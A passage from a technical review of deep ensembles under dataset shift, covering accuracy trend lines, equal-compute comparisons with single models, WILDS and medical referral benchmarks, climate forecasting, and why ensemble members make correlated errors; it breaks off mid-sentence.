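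They explain the line with a simple model. Suppose that two classes, $y = \pm 1$, are equally common and that inputs are Gaussian with mean $y\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy $\Phi\bigl(\theta\cdot\mu / (\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)\bigr)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Now let a shift multiply $\mu$ by $\alpha$, move it a fixed distance in a random direction, and multiply $\sigma$ by $\gamma$. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to $\theta$, so the random move hardly affects accuracy and

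$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{in}}).$$

All linear classifiers therefore lie near one line when both axes use the scale $\Phi^{-1}$, as in the plots of Miller and colleagues. An ensemble that averages the scores of linear classifiers also lies near this line, because the average is itself a linear classifier. A model can depart from the line if its training data contains information about the direction of the shift, which may be why extra data sometimes helps.

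### Where ensembles fall

Abe and colleagues added ensembles to these plots. They took 137 CIFAR-10 models from Miller and colleagues and the 78 standard ImageNet models from Taori and colleagues. They also trained ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, with five seeds each, and formed ensembles by averaging four of the five at a time. Then they plotted error, NLL, Brier score and a calibration error on shifted data against the same metric on in-distribution data.

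The ensembles followed the same trend as the single networks. On ImageNetV2, the $R^2$ for error was above 0.99 for both groups, and their fitted coefficients were almost equal (0.105 and 0.101). The CINIC-10 evidence is less precise, with coefficients of 0.029 for single networks, fitted to only 54 models, and 0.039 for ensembles. The difference is about 1.6 standard errors, which is consistent with either a shared trend or a modest difference. For CIFAR-10.1, only the plots are usable, because the table of fits repeats the CINIC-10 numbers.

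The results for calibration are the least conclusive. Abe and colleagues used a version of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them. On ImageNetV2, the models fell into two clusters and a line explained only about a tenth of the variation, so there was no single trend to compare the ensembles against. With ordinary ECE, there was no clear trend on any of the datasets, and the ensembles' ECE on CIFAR-10.1 was somewhat better than their in-distribution ECE would suggest. The claim that ensembles add nothing beyond the trend is therefore well supported for accuracy but less so for calibration, which is the property people most often recommend them for.

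Ensembles with mixed architectures also followed the trend. Abe and colleagues grouped models by in-distribution accuracy and drew four at random from one group to form each ensemble, so its members had similar accuracy. All the members came from the two collections of existing models, so the result may not apply to a combination like that of Kumar and colleagues, who averaged a standard model with one trained for robustness. Ensembles that need less compute also followed the trend, but this test covered only 18 models, all using Monte Carlo dropout or MIMO.

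### Why the gain is still real

An ensemble can be on the trend line and still be more accurate than its members under shift. Suppose $\alpha/\gamma = 0.7$ in the formula above, and that a single network has 90% accuracy on familiar scans while an ensemble of such networks has 92%. The trend then predicts 81.5% accuracy on shifted scans for the single network and 83.7% for the ensemble. The ensemble's effective robustness is zero, but it classifies an extra 2.2% of the shifted scans correctly. Taori and colleagues call this gain relative robustness, and it is what matters to a hospital deciding whether to add members to a network it already has.

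The trend does not rule out disagreement as the source of the gain either. By the variance identity for the Brier score, an ensemble improves on its members' mean score by exactly the amount they disagree, on every test set. A single network with the same score must have reached it in some other way, such as by learning better features, but a plot of test scores can't show this difference.

The plots also cannot show what happens on shifts that have no trend. Miller and colleagues found no trend for tissue slides from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new ones. Effective robustness has no clear meaning there, because in-distribution accuracy does not predict accuracy on the new slides. The trend was also weak for CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise ($R^2 = 0.44$), but much stronger when the noise had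 the same covariance as the images ($R^2 = 0.93$). The simple model predicts this stronger trend because such noise scales up the existing variation equally in every direction.

### Gains on the same images

Abe and colleagues also asked whether an ensemble and a larger network improve the same predictions. They compared an ensemble of four 18-layer residual networks with one much wider network, WideResNet-18-4. The two had matching Brier scores and almost equal accuracy on CIFAR-10 (94.26% and 94.28%) and CIFAR-10.1 (86.10% and 86.26%). For each image, the researchers calculated how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on the Brier score of a single small network. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

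These correlations arise partly because both improvements are measured from the same starting score, the small network's. If the small network was badly wrong about an image, almost any other model would improve on it. If the three models' scores varied equally and every pair of scores was equally correlated, the correlation between the improvements would be 0.5. Abe and colleagues found no significant difference between the original pairs and the controls, which paired two single networks or two ensembles of similar accuracy. On these datasets, the ensemble's improvements were about as similar to the large network's as one would expect from any two models of that accuracy.

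This need not conflict with the 2019 benchmark, where doubling a network's filters did not help under medium or heavy corruption. Ovadia and colleagues chose their wider network for its size, while Abe and colleagues chose theirs because it was as accurate as the ensemble. The extra filters in the 2019 benchmark may have added little accuracy on clean images, in which case we would expect from the trend little improvement on corrupted ones. Together, the results suggest that a single network can match an ensemble, but that making a network larger may not be enough to achieve this.

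### Equal budgets for image classifiers

Kondratyuk, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models*, compared models by the number of arithmetic operations they need per image. On CIFAR-10, eight narrow networks matched the 95% accuracy of one network four times as wide, with 80 million operations instead of 150 million. On ImageNet they used EfficientNets, which range in size from b0 up to b7. Two b3 networks were more accurate than one b4 and needed fewer operations, but ensembles of b0 networks were much less efficient than a single b1. Kondratyuk and colleagues trained the EfficientNets without the strong data augmentation of the original recipe, which may have put the larger networks at a disadvantage.

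*Wisdom of Committees* (2020) reports the same pattern, with single networks more accurate at small compute budgets and ensembles more accurate at large ones. It suggests that large networks have little systematic error, so most of their error varies between training runs and can be reduced by averaging. It also finds that an ensemble often takes much less compute to train than an equally accurate single network.

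Ensembles and single models can also be compared at an equal number of weights. In *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget*, Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov (2020) compared a standard wide residual network on CIFAR-100 with an ensemble of sixteen networks, each about a quarter as wide, that together had the same number of weights. The ensemble was 82.5% accurate, and the single network was 80.6% accurate.

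Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, show how to estimate the best split without training every option. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ be the mean and variance, over random seeds, of the probability that a network gives to the true class of an input. Expanding the logarithm around $\mu$ gives the expected NLL of an ensemble of $n$ networks:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{NLL}_n] = -\log\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{2n\mu^2} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{n^2}\right).$$

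For example, if the probability is equally likely to be 0.9, 0.6 or 0.3, then $\mu = 0.6$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.06$. Without the last term, the formula gives 0.594 for one network, close to the exact value of 0.607, and 0.527 for five networks. The remaining gain from adding members shrinks roughly as $1/n$, and exactly as $1/n$ for the Brier score. The formula also holds on shifted inputs, though a shift changes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$.

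In their experiments, NLL fell slightly more slowly than $1/n$, but regularly enough to extrapolate. Using six trained networks of each size, they predicted the best number of networks for a given total number of weights, and the prediction was usually either correct or one tested option away. The best number was more than one for a wide range of totals, including some below that of a single standard network. They tuned weight decay and dropout for each network size and fitted a temperature before every comparison. Without the temperature, a larger network could have a worse NLL because it was more overconfident.

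These equal-budget tests used clean images, but the accuracy trend suggests that their results should often hold for shifted images too. If several small networks are more accurate than one large network on clean images, and both follow the same trend line, the small networks should also be more accurate under shift. Consistent with this, the thin ensembles of Havasi and colleagues did better on corrupted CIFAR-100 images than a single network of about the same total size.

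*No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) proves that, for random-feature regression with a fixed total number of features, one large model always has the lowest test error if it is optimally regularised. Like the theory of Dern and colleagues, the theorem concerns in-distribution error and models that do not learn their features. It still raises the possibility that ensembles win some comparisons because the large network was poorly regularised. Lobacheva and colleagues suspected insufficient regularisation when their largest networks gained less from averaging.

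### Equal budgets for language models

Recent work on language models tests this possibility more directly. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens, or pieces of text, and tuned the weight decay for each model size. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this tuning, the loss (NLL per token) of a single model with $N$ billion parameters followed

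$$\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43,$$

so even an infinitely large model should not get below 3.43. Ensembles of models with 300 million parameters approached a limit of 3.34, and three members were enough to get below 3.43. When Kim and colleagues chose the settings to suit a large ensemble, with less weight decay and more passes through the data, the limit fell to 3.27. Poor regularisation of the large models therefore does not explain the ensembles' advantage here.

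Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, found a similar advantage on 100 million tokens. Four-member ensembles had a loss 0.12 to 0.20 lower than wider or deeper single models with the same training budget. The researchers used no weight decay, so this result alone does not rule out poor regularisation as the explanation.

Single models usually do better than ensembles when there is much more training text. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compared ensembles of two or three models with one larger model, keeping either total parameters and training data equal or total training compute equal. Most of the ensembles had a higher loss than the single model, but the gap generally narrowed as models grew.

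Their explanation compares two rates of improvement. Suppose the part of the loss that depends on model size is $aN^{-\alpha}$ and the gain from averaging infinitely many members is $cN^{-\gamma}$. With the same training data, $S$ models of size $N$ beat one model of size $SN$ when

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right) c N^{-\gamma} > a\left(1 - S^{-\alpha}\right) N^{-\alpha}.$$

The left side is the gain from averaging and the right side is the gain from the larger model. For a pair with $\alpha = 0.3$, averaging gives the larger gain when $cN^{-\gamma}$ exceeds about 38% of $aN^{-\alpha}$. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that $\gamma$ is smaller than $\alpha$, so the gain from averaging shrinks more slowly as $N$ grows and should eventually be larger. This extrapolation depends on both power laws continuing to hold.

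The crossover can come earlier under dataset shift. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested the models on music notation, chess games, chemical formulas and mathematical proofs, some of which were unlike the models' training data. Ensemble members sometimes disagreed several times as much on these as on ordinary text, and in several model families some ensembles beat the larger model. An ensemble that does worse than the larger model on familiar text but better on unfamiliar text would be above the single-model trend, unlike the image classifiers Abe and colleagues studied. Confirming this would require fitting a trend to many language models.

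The amount of data may explain much of the difference between these studies. Kim et al. and Yang et al. reused small datasets, on which a larger model can overfit, while many models in the third study had trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. A hospital with a few thousand labelled scans is probably closer to the small-dataset case, at least if it trains its networks from scratch.

### Finding the single model

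Abe and colleagues still consider ensembling a reliable way to improve a given network on both in-distribution and shifted data. The hospital can train four more copies with its existing code, and averaging the five networks' predictions is guaranteed to improve on their mean NLL and Brier score unless they all agree. To match the ensemble with a single network, the hospital would have to search for a suitable design and tune it, and the search might fail.

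Kim and colleagues found that such a network can exist even when ordinary training does not produce it. They trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight. This model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best ordinary model of that size, and its loss was below the 3.43 limit for single models trained in the usual way. It takes no more compute to run than one member of the ensemble, but they had to train the ensemble first.

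If the hospital fine-tunes a large pretrained model, adding even one more copy doubles the computation. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) proposes pairing the large model with a much smaller one, fine-tuned separately, and reports that this can improve predictions even when the small model needs only a tenth as much computation.

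## Tests on shifts that arose in the real world

Tests on natural shifts, such as a change of hospital, country or year, are closer to what users face than tests on artificial corruption. But they rarely isolate a cause, and suitable datasets are scarce.

### Six WILDS datasets

Seligmann and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks and Bayesian methods on six datasets from WILDS, a public collection built from real applications.

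| Dataset | What the model predicts | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Animal species in camera-trap photographs (182 classes) | Camera location |
| FMoW | Use of land or buildings in satellite images (62 classes) | Year |
| RxRx1 | Genetic treatment of cells in microscope images (1,139 classes) | Laboratory batch |
| PovertyMap | Wealth of an area from satellite images (a number) | Country |
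| CivilComments | Whether an online comment is toxic (2 classes) | Demographic group mentioned |
| Amazon | Star rating of a product review (5 classes) | Reviewer |

They used convolutional networks for the four image tasks and DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, for the two text tasks. All the networks except those for PovertyMap started from pretrained weights.

ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so Seligmann and colleagues added a signed version that drops the absolute value:

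$$\mathrm{sECE} = \sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{|B_s|}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_s)-\mathrm{conf}(B_s)\bigr).$$

A negative signed error means that the model is overconfident overall, and a positive one means that it is underconfident. The sum over bins simplifies to the model's accuracy minus its mean confidence, so unlike ECE, it does not depend on the choice of bins. However, errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose 60% of predictions have confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.90, and the other 40% have confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.775. The signed error is zero, although the ECE is 6%. In the WILDS results, the signed error and the ECE usually had nearly the same magnitude, so most models erred in one direction.

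### Wildlife, satellite images and cells

The table gives the results on shifted data for the five classification tasks. The mean confidences follow from the accuracies and signed errors in the paper's appendix.

| | Accuracy, single | Accuracy, ensemble | Confidence, single | Confidence, ensemble | ECE, single | ECE, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 70.8% | 75.2% | 84.8% | 76.7% | 14.0% | 1.9% |
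| FMoW | 51.8% | 56.9% | 87.1% | 69.7% | 35.3% | 12.8% |
| RxRx1 | 8.3% | 12.2% | 34.5% | 18.3% | 26.2% | 7.1% |
| CivilComments | 91.6% | 91.6% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Amazon | 65.5% | 65.9% | 72.2% | 71.7% | 6.7% | 5.8% |

On the three image tasks, ensembles of five networks were four to five points more accurate than single networks and much less overconfident. Most of the improvement in calibration came from lower confidence and the rest from higher accuracy. On FMoW, for example, confidence fell by 17 points and accuracy rose by 5. The members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained network and initially differed only in their new output layers, so these gains did not require fully independent training.

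The single networks' probabilities were sometimes worse than a uniform guess. On RxRx1, giving all 1,139 treatments the same probability would result in an NLL of $\ln 1139 \approx 7.04$, while the single network had an NLL of 7.20 and the ensemble 5.68.

Monte Carlo dropout hardly helped here, although it had greatly reduced ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images in the 2019 benchmark. Its ECE was 13.8% on iWildCam, 34.9% on FMoW and 28.8% on RxRx1, close to the single network's or worse. This fits Roschewitz and colleagues' warning about relying on synthetic corruptions.

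The deep ensembles remained overconfident on all five classification tasks. The underconfidence that Seligmann and colleagues describe appeared mainly in ensembles of Bayesian networks, whose members were already less confident. On iWildCam, a single network with a Laplace approximation was 5.2 points overconfident, and an ensemble of such networks was 4.6 points underconfident.

In the 2019 benchmark, the ensemble's advantage was largest under heavy corruption. The WILDS datasets with usable results on both familiar and shifted data don't show this pattern. On RxRx1, an ensemble raised accuracy from 10.5% to 15.6% on familiar batches and from 8.3% to 12.2% on new ones, an increase of about half in both cases. On PovertyMap, it reduced the mean squared error by 12% on the in-distribution test and by 7% in new countries. These shifts may be too mild to show the effect.

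The comparison can't be made for iWildCam because the appendix's in-distribution figures for the ensemble are probably wrong. They show the ensemble as less accurate than a single network (75.2% against 81.3%), but they are nearly identical to its figures for new cameras. The ensemble of Laplace networks, whose figures differ between the two sets of images, was more accurate than its members on the in-distribution images.

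On PovertyMap, the main score is the lower of two correlations between predicted and actual wealth, one for urban areas and one for rural areas. The ensemble scored 0.520 and the single network 0.487, but each figure has a margin of about 0.075, so the difference could be chance. Calibration improved more clearly. The share of true values inside the prediction intervals differed from the intended share by an average of 38 percentage points for single networks and 28 for the ensemble. Every network assumed a fixed standard deviation of 0.1, while the typical error in new countries was about 0.52, so the intervals were bound to be far too narrow. Disagreement between members widened the ensemble's intervals, but they were still much too narrow.

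The margins of error for the image classifiers are also too small. Seligmann and colleagues trained six networks for each method and formed each ensemble from five of them, so any two ensembles shared four members. Results would probably vary more if each ensemble were trained from scratch.

### Tissue slides from another hospital

WILDS also includes Camelyon17, in which models must detect tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital. Seligmann and colleagues traced most of the loss of accuracy on the new slides to batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network by their mean and variance. Networks normally store the mean and variance during training, but these values do not suit slides that look different. Calculating them from each batch of test slides instead removed the whole gap in accuracy between familiar and new hospitals, as well as the large differences between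 training runs. Stored statistics may therefore explain some of the wide spread that Miller and colleagues found among models on tissue slides.

Here it helped to find the cause of the shift, since averaging may do little about a problem that every member shares.

The finding also affects how to interpret the other image results. Seligmann and colleagues never used stored statistics for batch normalisation, which let their networks adapt slightly to the shifted data during testing. A hospital that processes one scan at a time has no batch from which to calculate new statistics, so its networks might do worse than these tests suggest.

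### Fine-tuned text models

Averaging fine-tuned DistilBERT models barely changed their accuracy or confidence. The unchanged confidence suggests that the members predicted the same label for almost every comment and review. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members reached nearly the same solution because fine-tuning began from the same starting point. Too little training is an unlikely explanation, because the CivilComments models trained for 84,000 steps, not far below the 97,000 for the iWildCam models, whose ensembles did well.

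Variational inference on the last layer was more successful, raising accuracy on Amazon from 65.5% to 69.5%, though the ECE also rose, from 6.7% to 15.4%. Part of the accuracy gain may come from weaker regularisation. On CivilComments, an ordinary network also became more accurate when Seligmann and colleagues reduced its weight decay, but not as accurate as the variational one.

Averaging did help these variational networks. On Amazon, an ensemble of them had the best accuracy (70.9%) and NLL (0.748) of any method, with an ECE of 10.5%. The NLL was 0.898 for one variational network and 0.800 for the ordinary ensemble. Text models can therefore benefit from averaging, at least if the ensemble members differ enough. Both text tasks used the same small language model, so it is unclear how far the failure of ordinary ensembles extends to other models.

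### Regions and groups

An average over all the test data can hide groups that gain little. WILDS gives separate results for some groups, and the table shows the largest differences for ordinary ensembles.

| | Accuracy, single | Accuracy, ensemble | ECE, single | ECE, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, all regions | 51.8% | 56.9% | 35.3% | 12.8% |
| FMoW, worst region | 31.0% | 34.2% | 52.6% | 27.1% |
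| CivilComments, all comments | 91.6% | 91.6% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| CivilComments, worst group | 42.0% | 41.9% | 35.3% | 34.9% |

On FMoW, the ensemble removed 11% of the errors overall but only 5% of those in the worst region. Theisen and colleagues' bounds suggest a possible reason, which is that a group with more errors needs correspondingly more disagreement between ensemble members to benefit as much. Calibration improved by a similar number of points overall and in the worst region, but the ensemble's confidence in the worst region was still 27 points too high. This was more than twice the overall ECE, so checking only the overall figure would have led to an underestimate of the calibration error there.

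The CivilComments networks were less than 50% accurate on the worst group, and averaging their predictions made no difference. Last-layer variational inference raised accuracy on that group to 53.7%, but its predictions were just as overconfident. SWAG, the Gaussian approximation around one trained network, had a much lower ECE on the group, at 19.7%, but its ECE over all comments rose to 15.2% because it lowered confidence even where the original network had been well calibrated.

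Averaging can also help on rare classes. On iWildCam, Seligmann and colleagues measured macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each species equal weight, however rare. The ensemble raised it from 0.280 to 0.312.

### Comparison with temperature scaling

Seligmann and colleagues did not test temperature scaling, so their results do not show how much of the improvement in calibration could have come from lowering a single network's confidence. Daxberger and colleagues included it in their WILDS experiments on Camelyon17, FMoW, PovertyMap and the two text datasets, fitting the temperature on in-distribution data. On the shifted classification data, temperature scaling, the last-layer Laplace approximation and ensembles were about equally well calibrated, and the Laplace approximation was much better calibrated than an unmodified network.

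Their ensembles differed from standard deep ensembles because each combined five models supplied with WILDS, some trained with methods designed for dataset shift. Accuracy and diversity therefore both depended on how the models had been trained. The comparison still suggests that a large part of an ensemble's calibration advantage over an uncorrected network may be achievable with much less computation. Some of the advantage may still require an ensemble, because Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles were better calibrated than their members on natural shifts even when both had been calibrated.

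The two WILDS studies disagree about the Laplace approximation. In Seligmann and colleagues' tests on FMoW, it reached only 37.1% accuracy, compared with 51.8% for an ordinary network, and using 100 samples instead of ten did not help. They think Daxberger and colleagues got better results because they started from the supplied models. The two groups also calculated the predictions differently, so performance may also depend on how a method is implemented.

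### Referring uncertain eye scans

In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) tested how well networks' uncertainty can be used to select the scans that a doctor should see. They trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and referred the scans with the highest predictive entropy to an imagined expert. The networks diagnosed the remaining scans.

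In the first test, the training images came from the United States and the shifted images from India, where the patients and equipment differed. The table shows accuracy without referral and the share of all errors that were in the referred half of the scans, calculated from the published accuracies. Random referral would catch 50% of the errors. All ensembles had three members.

| | Accuracy, US | Errors caught, US | Accuracy, India | Errors caught, India |
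|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88.6% | 82% | 86.2% | 55% |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3% | 86% | 87.5% | 70% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9% | 86% | 86.8% | 55% |
| Dropout ensemble | 91.6% | 87% | 87.6% | 52% |
| Variational inference | 85.7% | 81% | 84.1% | 75% |
| Variational ensemble | 87.8% | 81% | 87.0% | 76% |

Accuracy fell by less than five points for every method on the Indian scans, but referral became much less useful. The single network and both dropout methods did little better than random referral. The deep ensemble still caught 70% of its errors, clearly more than the single network. The variational methods, which were the least accurate in this table on American scans, did better still. The dropout ensemble was the best method for referral on American scans but the worst on Indian ones, so a hospital could not have chosen well by testing referral only on its own data.

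Referring more of the Indian scans made the deep ensemble less accurate on those it kept. Its accuracy was 92.4% when it kept the half about which it was most certain, but 90.1% when it kept only the most certain 30%. The ensemble was therefore less accurate on the most certain 30% than on the next 20%, for which these figures imply an accuracy of about 96%.

Band and colleagues judge the methods more harshly, concluding that for most of them referral was no better than random. They base this on the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one. On Indian scans, the deep ensemble's AUC was 94.2% before referral, 91.2% with half of the scans referred and 67.4% with 70% referred. Accuracy can stay high while AUC falls if most of the remaining scans belong to one class and the errors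 are concentrated in the other. In a screening programme, these errors could be diseased eyes that the model confidently calls healthy, so accuracy after referral is not enough to judge a method.

Before referral, the deep ensemble's AUC was higher on Indian scans than on American ones (94.2% against 90.3%), even though its accuracy was lower and its ECE had risen from 6% to 8%. The ensemble also tended to be more certain about the Indian scans, so a hospital watching for a rise in average uncertainty would have missed the shift. Entropy was higher for a random Indian scan than for a random American one only 42% of the time.

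In the second test, Band and colleagues trained networks on eyes with at most moderate disease and tested them on severe cases.

| | Accuracy, severe cases | ECE | Accuracy with half referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74.4% | 23% | 93.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 74.5% | 15% | 89.8% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.4% | 6% | 99.5% |
| Dropout ensemble | 87.4% | 3% | 99.4% |

Here the deep ensemble was better calibrated than a single network but missed just as many severe cases, about one in four. It was also no better with referral, since the difference between 89.8% and 93.2% is about as large as the standard error. Dropout was far better on every measure. This may be partly due to training with dropout, because the dropout network was also more accurate on familiar cases (90.5% against 87.9%). But a dropout network had done poorly with referral on Indian scans, so neither dropout nor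 the ensemble was reliably better across the two shifts.

A small amount of labelled data from the new setting helped, even without training on it. Band and colleagues used 733 Indian scans, together with American scans, to choose hyperparameters. Accuracy and referral on the other Indian scans both improved considerably.

### Weather forecasts

*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) extends such tests beyond images with a dataset assembled from industrial sources. It covers weather prediction, machine translation and the motion of vehicles around self-driving cars. *Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) adds brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis and the power consumption of cargo ships.

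To measure referral, Malinin and colleagues replace a model's predictions with the correct answers, starting with the most uncertain, and plot the remaining error. A smaller area under this curve is better, but it can come from more accurate predictions alone. If a model has error $e$ and refers cases at random, the error falls in a straight line to zero and the area is $e/2$. Halving $e therefore halves the area even if the uncertainty estimates are uninformative. The area is useful for choosing a complete system, but it must be compared with $e/2$ to show whether the uncertainty estimates helped.

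In the weather task, models trained on tropical, dry and mild climates between September and early April were tested on snowy and polar climates between May and July. Averaging ten models reduced the typical temperature error from 1.60 to 1.52 degrees on familiar data and from 2.60 to 2.37 degrees on shifted data. For precipitation type, it raised accuracy by 1.5 points on familiar data and 2.2 points on shifted data. The gain from averaging was therefore larger under this natural shift. However, the models were boosted decision trees rather than neural networks, so the result is only indirect evidence about deep ensembles. Ensembles were the only uncertainty method in the main comparison, chosen partly because they are easy to apply to any task.

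### El Niño under climate change

McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, studied a shift that increases gradually over decades. They trained ensembles of 100 networks to predict El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, from three months of ocean temperatures, ocean heat and winds. For each of the next 24 months, each network gives probabilities for four classes, from strong La Niña (the cool phase) to strong El Niño. The data came from a climate model's simulations of the years 1850 to 2100, which make it possible to test the networks on a future climate. The shift is therefore projected rather than observed.

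McAfee and Barnes trained three ensembles, on data up to 1949, 2024 and 2098. They subtracted the average warming from the inputs, so the shift was mainly a change in how strongly temperatures and winds vary from month to month. They measured disagreement by the variance of the members' probabilities. The gain in Brier score had to grow with this variance, by the variance identity, so the open question was whether climate change would make the members disagree more.

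Forecasts began to worsen in the first half of the 21st century, and disagreement rose from about 2040. The gain in NLL, which the variance identity does not determine, also grew. Error and disagreement both rose less for the ensemble trained on the future climate, as expected if the increases reflected a lack of relevant training data. McAfee and Barnes cite a 2023 study by González-Abad and Baño-Medina in which the advantage of a ten-network ensemble for local temperatures also grew in a warmer climate.

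The mean entropy of the members, the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, was much less useful. For forecasts more than about ten months ahead, it fell slightly under the future climate even though the errors grew. A forecaster who relied on this average, or on the entropy of a single network, would have wrongly concluded that El Niño had become easier to predict.

In the familiar climate, for forecasts up to three months ahead, the ensemble was more accurate than its best member but had a worse NLL and Brier score. The members were already well calibrated, so averaging them left the ensemble underconfident, as Rahaman and Thiery's analysis predicts. Applying temperature scaling to the ensemble's predictions largely corrected this.

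Disagreement also did not indicate how large the errors would be. It rose by similar amounts whatever the state of the Pacific at the start of a forecast, while accuracy fell most for forecasts that started during La Niña. Disagreement would not rise if the Pacific began to respond differently to the same temperatures and winds, because the networks would receive familiar inputs and make the same predictions as before.

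## Ensembles whose members end up alike

Averaging fine-tuned DistilBERT models barely helped, apparently because the models predicted the same label for nearly every comment and review. Ensemble members can end up alike because they start from the same pretrained weights, because their design allows only a narrow range of good solutions, or because they all learn the same misleading feature from the training data.

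A formula in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows how much error remains after averaging. Suppose that each member's error has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two members' errors have correlation $\rho$. The error of the average of $M$ members then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right).$$

Adding members shrinks only the second term. The table gives the variances as multiples of $\sigma^2$.

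| Correlation $\rho$ | Error variance, 5 members | Error variance, unlimited members | Disagreement, 5 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

Disagreement here is the expected variance of the members' predictions around their average. This disagreement and the error variance of the average always sum to $\sigma^2$, as in the variance identity for the Brier score.

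Low disagreement can mean that all the members are right or that they share an error, and Afrin and Shihab prove that one cannot tell which from the members' outputs alone. If every member overestimates a scan's probability of disease by 0.2, the outputs match those of correct members on a scan whose true probability is 0.2 higher.

Models with different architectures can still make highly correlated errors. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) compared six classifiers of brain tumours in MRI scans. All six misclassified the same 52 of 1,600 test images, so even a perfect rule for choosing among them would have had an error rate of 3.25%. Their average had an error rate of 4.56% and was not significantly more accurate than the best single model, although it was the best calibrated. Some of the 52 images may be ambiguous or mislabelled, and choosing different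 members would not help with those.

### One pretrained network or several

A thousand labelled scans are too few to train a good network from scratch, so a hospital with that many would normally fine-tune a pretrained one. In *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning*, Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2020) asked whether the members of an ensemble of fine-tuned networks should differ in their pretraining or only in their fine-tuning. They used 19 image tasks with 1,000 labelled examples each, and built ensembles of up to 15 networks by greedy selection. All the networks in the table are 50-layer residual networks.

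| What varies between members | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (single network) | 70.6% |
| Fine-tuning seed | 74.9% |
| Fine-tuning hyperparameters | 75.6% |
| Pretraining seed | 76.5% |
| Pretraining data | 76.4% |
| Pretraining seed and data | 76.8% |

Ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning achieved most of the gain over a single network. Varying the pretraining added about one point to their best result. It mattered more under shift, on altered and newly collected versions of ImageNet, where ensembles with different pretraining data were on average 2.2 points more accurate than ensembles with different hyperparameters.

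Mustafa and colleagues made most of the members with different pretraining data by training one general network for two more passes on different subsets of the pretraining images. These members were therefore less independent than their different data suggests. Networks trained from scratch on those subsets generally did slightly worse, so members can start from the same network and still differ usefully, at least if they are then trained on different data.

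*To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues, 2023) examined whether longer or more aggressive fine-tuning could make up for having only one pretrained network. Networks fine-tuned from the same starting point lay in one region of low loss, which the paper calls the pre-train basin. Accuracy hardly dropped along the straight line between the weights of two such networks, unlike along the line between two networks trained from scratch.

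Sadrtdinov et al. tried to make the members of snapshot ensembles differ more by using higher learning rates and longer cycles. Moderate increases gave more diverse members and better ensembles. With larger increases, the members left the basin and their test accuracy fell, although they fitted the training images as well as before. They were overfitting the new task and losing the benefit of pretraining.

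A variant called StarSSE fine-tunes one network and then trains all the other members separately from that network, so they do not drift further from the starting point with every cycle. The table gives the accuracy of five-member ensembles after supervised pretraining.

| | One pretrained network | One pretrained network, StarSSE | Five pretrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.52% | 97.39% | 97.69% |
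| CIFAR-100 | 85.65% | 86.30% | 86.82% |
| SUN-397 (scenes) | 62.23% | 64.20% | 64.65% |

StarSSE closed about half of the gap on CIFAR-100 and four fifths of it on SUN-397, but its ensembles were less robust than ordinary ones on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. Similar members do have the advantage that their weights can be averaged to get a single network. On the corrupted images, a network averaged from StarSSE members was considerably more accurate than an ordinary ensemble fine-tuned from one pretrained network, and it takes a fifth of the computation to run.

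### Epistemic uncertainty collapse

Members can also become more alike as they get larger. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls the resulting fall in measured disagreement epistemic uncertainty collapse. The simplest case is an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. As these groups grow, each group's average approaches the same limit, the mean prediction over all random seeds, so the groups stop disagreeing. The networks inside them still differ, as the chain rule for mutual information shows:

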